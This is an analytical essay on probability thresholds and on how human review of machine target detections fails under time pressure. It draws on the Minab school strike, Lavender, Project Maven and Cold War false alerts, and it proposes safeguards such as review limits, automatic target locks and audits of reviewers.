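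The table can also be too strict because it sorts detections by the name of their use. Suppose an airport scanner flags a bag as a bomb and nobody can explain why. Clearing the hall could be classed as adverse action because it restricts hundreds of people, even though it lasts only an hour and accuses nobody. If a real bomb would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless evacuation, clearing the hall is justified when the chance of a bomb is above about one in 10,000. The evacuation therefore belongs with the minor precautions, but detaining the bag's owner overnight on the same detection does not.

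In other cases it is too lax, such as when re-tasking a satellite would leave a border unwatched during a crisis. The rows are therefore defaults for cases where the harms are ordinary. Whoever approves an unusual use should compare the two harms again and choose the row that fits them.

### Whether stakes belong in the assessment

In the discussion so far, an official weighs the stakes and an analyst supplies the probability. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep those jobs separate.

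*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid value judgments in their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. On this view, an analyst who writes "there is a launcher at the roadside" has already judged how much harm an error would do, perhaps without noticing.

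Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires a judgment about stakes, he argued, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants it for a child and a vet wants it for a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both, and applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If scientists instead report the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough to use the vaccine.

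Jeffrey's argument applies well to intelligence, because the same assessment may go to a minister considering talks and a commander considering a strike. Blum and Paté-Cornell faced the same difficulty because their method requires the analyst to weigh the consequences as a single decision-maker would. In 1941 the Army and the Navy had separate chiefs, so Blum and Paté-Cornell had to assume there was only one.

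Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.64 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.64, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's later defenders have not refuted Jeffrey. It also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that deciding what to believe, unlike deciding how to act, does not require a judgment about values.

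The more convincing answer to Jeffrey is practical. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines asking an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives. The expert's yes or no depends on both when the truck will arrive and how bad it would be if it hit you, and the expert may be unable to separate the two even in private. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must make value judgments partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

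The American scale of likelihood shows how this could happen. "Likely" and "very likely" meet at 80%, so an analyst whose estimate lies somewhere between 70 and 85% has to choose between them, and the evidence doesn't settle which. The analyst may choose the stronger phrase for fear of missing an attack, or the weaker one with the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons in mind.

Stakes affect a machine detection even earlier, when the model is built. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that engineers who build a model to sort cases into two classes are already trying to minimise the risk from its errors in the intended use. The launcher detector flagged 90% of launchers and one empty patch in 1,000. If its engineers raised the score needed for a flag, it might catch only 60% of launchers but flag one empty patch in 10,000. In peacetime a flag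 would then be right about 38% of the time instead of 8%. The original setting suits a search with satellite time to spare, while the stricter one suits a busy analyst. A military unit that receives a flag may not know which harm the person who chose the setting had in mind.

These points show that analysts won't fully reach the ideal of a probability free of judgments about stakes, but not that they should adjust the probability to suit the stakes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that missiles are moving but reports 60% because a missed attack would be terrible. The minister has already allowed for that by setting the bar for action at 50%. The minister acts, though neither thinks a 30% chance is enough, because the harm of a missed attack has been counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the event that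 treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, they can count the event once in the probability and again in the benefit of treatment.

Stakes should instead decide how hard analysts look before they report, whether they issue a warning and where engineers set the detector's cut-off score. The agency should record those choices. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) proposes a method for evaluating analysts that would help, because it measures separately how well they distinguish threats from noise and how readily they raise the alarm. Winsberg doubts that experts and officials can give each other such value judgements in a neat list. His objection is strong where scientists make thousands of modelling choices, and it applies in part to a detector's training data. But a cut-off score and the error rates on either side of it are much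 easier to write down.

Analysts can also give separate estimates for different circumstances instead of forcing a vague estimate into one number or phrase. The launcher analyst could report that the flag has an 8% chance of being right if the area is at peace and a 64% chance if the other side has mobilised, and that nobody yet knows which is true. Both figures are above a minister's 2% threshold for moving aircraft and below a commander's 90% threshold for a strike. Only someone whose threshold lies between the two figures needs the analyst to find out more before deciding.

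## Whether the tiers hold under time pressure

Finding out more takes time that a commander may not have. In the threshold model, delay reduces the benefit of acting, so a check that takes all night may not be worth ordering for a launcher that can drive away in an hour. But people in a hurry also skip checks they have time for.

The tiers can fail under time pressure in three ways. A commander can skip the check by ordering a strike on the roadside without waiting for the optical photograph. An officer can open the photograph and press "approve" a few seconds later without really checking it. Or a helicopter crew can mistake the cue for a judgment, hearing "possible launcher" as "launcher" and firing without noticing that somebody still had to decide what the object was. Each failure needs its own remedy, since software that stops commanders from skipping a check does not stop an officer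 from approving everything.

### Minab: commanders skip the gate

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Counts of the dead differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, CNN). *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press) reports that a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes that day. The mission counted 22 of those deaths in another town, which leaves 156 for Minab.

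The gate in this case was a warning in a database. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the software that staff used to develop targets (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Commanders approved the strikes anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

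Anyone who compared satellite images would have seen the problem. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard. These details come from 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting by China's state news agency Xinhua. According to the same summary, Pentagon leaders kept pushing junior officers for targets, so staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. That order was sensible, but it was a mistake to leave fixed sites available for attack when nobody had re-checked them.

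*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the software through which commanders use Maven's detections and other data, helped them identify top-priority targets and choose weapons throughout the campaign. Investigators examined whether AI models or other software had caused the error in the Minab school strike, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes cited in press reports, but none of these accounts describes a detector that flagged the school as a military site. The compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled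 over decades, so the strike is a test of whether a gate holds but provides very little evidence about detectors.

US responsibility is well supported, although the administration has not directly accepted it. Officials confirmed it to several news organisations, and The Washington Post (2026) reported within two weeks that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which fits an out-of-date entry on that list better than a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The claim that commanders bypassed the warnings is less well supported because it depends on anonymous sources. A US official gave Cohen a partly compatible account of failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

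The Pentagon's own findings might settle the matter, but O'Connor reported on 26 November that it had still not released them. The officer in charge submitted them in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Asked in July whether he would publish the report, President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had not chosen those targets at that speed, so the pace excuses the bypass less than it seems to. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look again at a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and pass anything odd to software that compares images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that here. The US government also chose the day the war began, and the fence had been visible for ten years.

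The military case for hitting as much as possible before an enemy can react is much stronger for launchers and aircraft, which move, than for a compound that had been in the same place since at least 2013. Delaying a strike on a fixed base by two days would barely have reduced its value. American forces went on to hit 13,000 targets in the first month, so planners could have left the unchecked sites until the second week.

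### Lavender: twenty seconds for each name

A gate can also stay in place without checking anything. The best-known account of this concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

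The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. The army then let units adopt its lists without requiring anyone to check why the machine had picked a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

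The arithmetic supports him, if the account is right. Suppose 90 of every 100 marked people are militants, all of them men, and 95% of the people marked by mistake are men too. Checking for a male voice or name removes one mistake in 20, which raises the probability that a name is correct from 90% to about 90.5%. The detection is still at level 1 on the scale of understanding after the gate, although the record now shows that a human approved it.

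The Israeli military disputed this description, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

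Both sides could be describing the same 20 seconds, but they disagree about the work that came before. If an analyst had already spent an hour on a name, a brief final approval would be harmless. Later reporting favours the officers on this point. The Washington Post's *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war* (2024) cites two people familiar with the system who said that the army had once required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any corroboration. The military maintained that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

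In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if the figures are correct, they do not measure how well officers checked the names Lavender produced, because people died in many kinds of attack and the total also depended on how much civilian harm the military permitted.

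It is established that Lavender existed and that analysts used it. The accusation that they approved its output almost automatically rests on anonymous sources, and the military denies it. A log of how long each analyst spent on each name and how many names the analyst rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

### Barisha: from a detection to a strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. US helicopters attacked their vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

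Most of the surveillance on the night of the raid was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a longer version of the article.

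As far as this account goes, the software was right that there was a vehicle on the road. It drew attention to something people had overlooked, which is its role in the lowest tier. The error was to conclude that the men inside were a threat, since a box labelled "vehicle" is no evidence of that. Somebody therefore seems to have treated a cue as a judgment.

The published account doesn't describe what the commander or the helicopter crews saw between the detection and the attack, so it's unclear whether the lead-only rule held. If they watched the vehicle and decided for themselves that it was hostile, the mistake was theirs and Maven only pointed them to the vehicle. If they fired because a machine had reported something near the raid, nobody judged whether the vehicle was hostile. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The deaths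 and the injury are well documented, but the account of Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting.

Shabibi also analyses Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. But the number of strikes its algorithms assisted is still classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether Maven contributed to the increase in harm that followed.

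An official inquiry found the same failure in an older case. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer, which used fixed rules and no machine learning, had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because of its flight path. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004) states that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

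The crew did have a gate, because a person had to authorise the launch. But they had been taught to treat the machine's label as the answer, and they had a minute to decide with almost nothing to check it against. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

### A procedure built for minutes

A minute is sometimes long enough for a check. During the Cold War, American officers expected a missile from a Soviet submarine to arrive within roughly ten minutes of launch and one from the Soviet Union within about thirty. They built tiers to fit those times. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the tiers in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

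When a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers at the main command posts compared their data on a call named a Missile Display Conference. Most calls ended there. If the threat remained, the officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference with senior commanders such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its participants could order steps to help American forces survive an attack, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. The president, who alone could order retaliation, would join only if a Missile Attack Conference was called.

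The system produced 3,703 alarms in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Officers dismissed the great majority as routine, but in 147 cases they had to evaluate whether the Soviet Union might be attacking.

In the most alarming case, on 9 November 1979, test data entered the live warning system, and screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters showed a large Soviet attack. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Missile crews went on higher alert, about ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Meanwhile, NORAD officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly. None had detected a launch, and within about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack.

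On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later many more. Controllers told bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Officers at the Pentagon then saw warnings too and convened a display conference, then a threat conference. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific. But the numbers on the screens rose and fell in no pattern that a real attack would produce, screens at different command posts disagreed, and the sensor sites again had nothing to report. NORAD kept the equipment running in the same configuration to trace the fault, and three days later it produced another false warning, which sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again. Engineers found that a 46-cent chip had failed and was putting stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

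The alarms set off many actions, but all of them could be reversed, and no alarm reached the level of the president. Two features of the procedure seem to have stopped them. First, people checked the screens against the sensors. Both faults lay in the computers and communications links between the sensors and the screens, so a call to a radar site bypassed the failed part. A second screen fed by the same computer would have repeated the error, as the witness did in the Williams case. Second, each level allowed only certain actions. Officers could start an engine before they knew whether the warning was true because they could also switch it off.

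The operators at the sensor sites also had observations to examine, because a missile leaves a heat trail that an infrared satellite can detect and then a track on radar. The officers could therefore reach level 4 on the scale of understanding within minutes by asking those operators. The Patriot crew could not do this, and neither can an analyst who has only a few bright pixels.

The success was partly due to lucky timing. Neither year had a crisis that made an attack plausible, so officers had good reason to doubt their screens. *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) describes a false alarm on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. A radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, after a test tape had run while a satellite came over the horizon. The officers at NORAD had too little time to check, and learned that the report was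 false when no explosion followed.

Reversible steps have dangers too. Soviet radars might have detected the American aircraft taking off and triggered a similar procedure in Moscow. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was more troubled that the staff had grown used to false alerts. Holding seven conferences a day gave the officers excellent practice, but after thousands of them, they had reason to expect that the next warning would be false.

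### How haste changes reliance on a machine

Unlike cases such as these, experiments can show how much of an error came from haste and how much from trusting a machine, at least with volunteers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who relies too much on automated advice about security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much they relied on the advice.

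A short course on AI could therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on a detector than no course at all. However, the participants were members of the public, and an air-defence officer has seen far more aircraft. The experiment also compared people and kinds of advice but not short and long deadlines, so it can't show the effect of time pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues (2024) varied the deadline in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer on its advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it appeared to make the errors larger, because hurried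 experts moved further towards the AI's wrong estimate.

With so few experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often people switched. Its result still makes sense, because an expert without time to recount the cells can notice that a figure looks odd but can't work out how far to adjust it.

The advice in Rosbach's study was usually useful. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to useless advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images of targets, decided from memory whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were also more confident when the robot happened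 to agree with them.

These participants were civilians who knew that nobody would die. But much like an officer with 20 seconds for each name, they had seen the evidence too briefly to be sure of it and couldn't look again.

People may also differ in how they respond to pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with several forms of AI help. A deadline changed which form worked best. How much a person over-relied on AI was a key predictor of how they used it. An agency therefore can't assume that a procedure that works for its most careful reviewer will work for the others.

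The experiments firmly support the view that wrong advice sways people, and more weakly support the view that deadlines make them follow it more often. None of them reproduces the pressure of a superior demanding more targets, which may matter most in war. At Minab, the machine correctly advised officers to stop and check, but they skipped the warnings.

### Remedies for haste

The simplest remedy is to limit how many detections one person may review. If a proper review of a proposed target takes 15 minutes, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle 480 a day. If software proposes 1,000, each gets about seven minutes, even though no one has decided that seven minutes is enough. With a limit, the other 520 wait. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators now have very little time to review the intelligence on a target, and that mistakes will follow.

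Commanders will object that some of the 520 targets are launchers that will be gone by morning. Reviewing mobile targets first, as the staff did before Minab, can answer much of this objection, provided that unreviewed targets can't be attacked. An army can also get around a limit by counting clerks as reviewers or by splitting one review into three short ones, so the limit has to specify what a review contains as well as how long it takes.

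The second half of that remedy requires a check that nobody can waive on the spot. According to CNN's sources, the warnings about Minab reached the commanders, who could dismiss them. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same warning, the warnings also gave commanders little help in deciding which targets to worry about. Software could instead remove a target from the strike list once its last review was more than, say, a year old, and restore it only after someone outside the command that wanted the strike had looked at a recent image.

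Such a lock could lead to deaths if it delayed an attack on a launcher that was about to fire. An exception for immediate self-defence that expired after a few hours and left a record would cover that case. It wouldn't have covered an attack on a compound from a list compiled years earlier.

Locks do not stop the people who write the rules from changing them, however. US forces had added checks in recent years, including the use of multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised on civilians near a target, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm and lowered the level at which officers could authorise lethal force. NSPM-11 then withdrew the general AI safeguards in June 2026. Detroit's rules on facial recognition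 are stronger because a federal court can enforce them. No court does this for classified target lists, and the nearest substitute is probably a law that requires the Pentagon to report every waiver to Congress.

AI could do some of the checking itself. Albergotti writes that a closer look at the satellite images, or an ordinary internet search, could have revealed the school. The Decoder reports that the military had also missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school, and that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. An unexplained detection that a target may be a school can still be good enough to delay a strike. If hitting a school would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless one-day pause, a pause is justified whenever the chance of a school exceeds about one in 1,000. Because the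 lead-only rule restricts action, it gives no reason to keep unexplained detections from stopping a strike. But the software would have to put the target on hold automatically, or commanders could ignore its alert as they ignored the database's.

The missile-warning conferences suggest a third remedy, preparing a reversible step for each level of certainty. A commander who receives the radar flag on the launcher could move aircraft away from the border, send a drone to watch the road and ready a strike without launching it. If the drone shows a crane, everyone stands down. This works when the reversible step gives the commander more time to decide. Such a step may not have been available at Barisha, where soldiers on the ground were 300 metres from an unknown vehicle and might have had only seconds. A force that prepares a strike may also find it hard to stop, especially if the other side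 has noticed the preparations.

An agency can test whether reviewers are checking detections by auditing how often they reject them. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches four-fifths of its errors and never rejects a correct detection. That reviewer should reject about 8% of cases, and the chance of no rejections in 50 cases is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. Reviewing 50 names takes 17 minutes at the pace the Israeli officer described, so within a day or two an auditor could become suspicious of an officer who rejects none.

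The test weakens as the detector improves. If the detector were right 99% of the time, even the careful reviewer would have a 67% chance of approving 50 cases in a row. A quota for refusals would make things worse, because a hurried officer could meet it by refusing cases at random. Airports use a better method, in which X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. An agency could similarly add files it knows to be wrong to the queue, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many each reviewer approves. The software would have to intercept those files before they reached anyone who could carry out an attack.

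An agency also has to check the results of a strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon does this through a three-stage damage assessment. For Minab, the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it, and that the two could not run at once.

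CNN's sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, the same agency had carried out a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a request. Its findings contradicted the president's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. If that is why nobody ordered the review of Minab, officers still choosing targets in Iran went without its lessons for months. Such a review should therefore be automatic after any strike that kills civilians, without a request from the command responsible.
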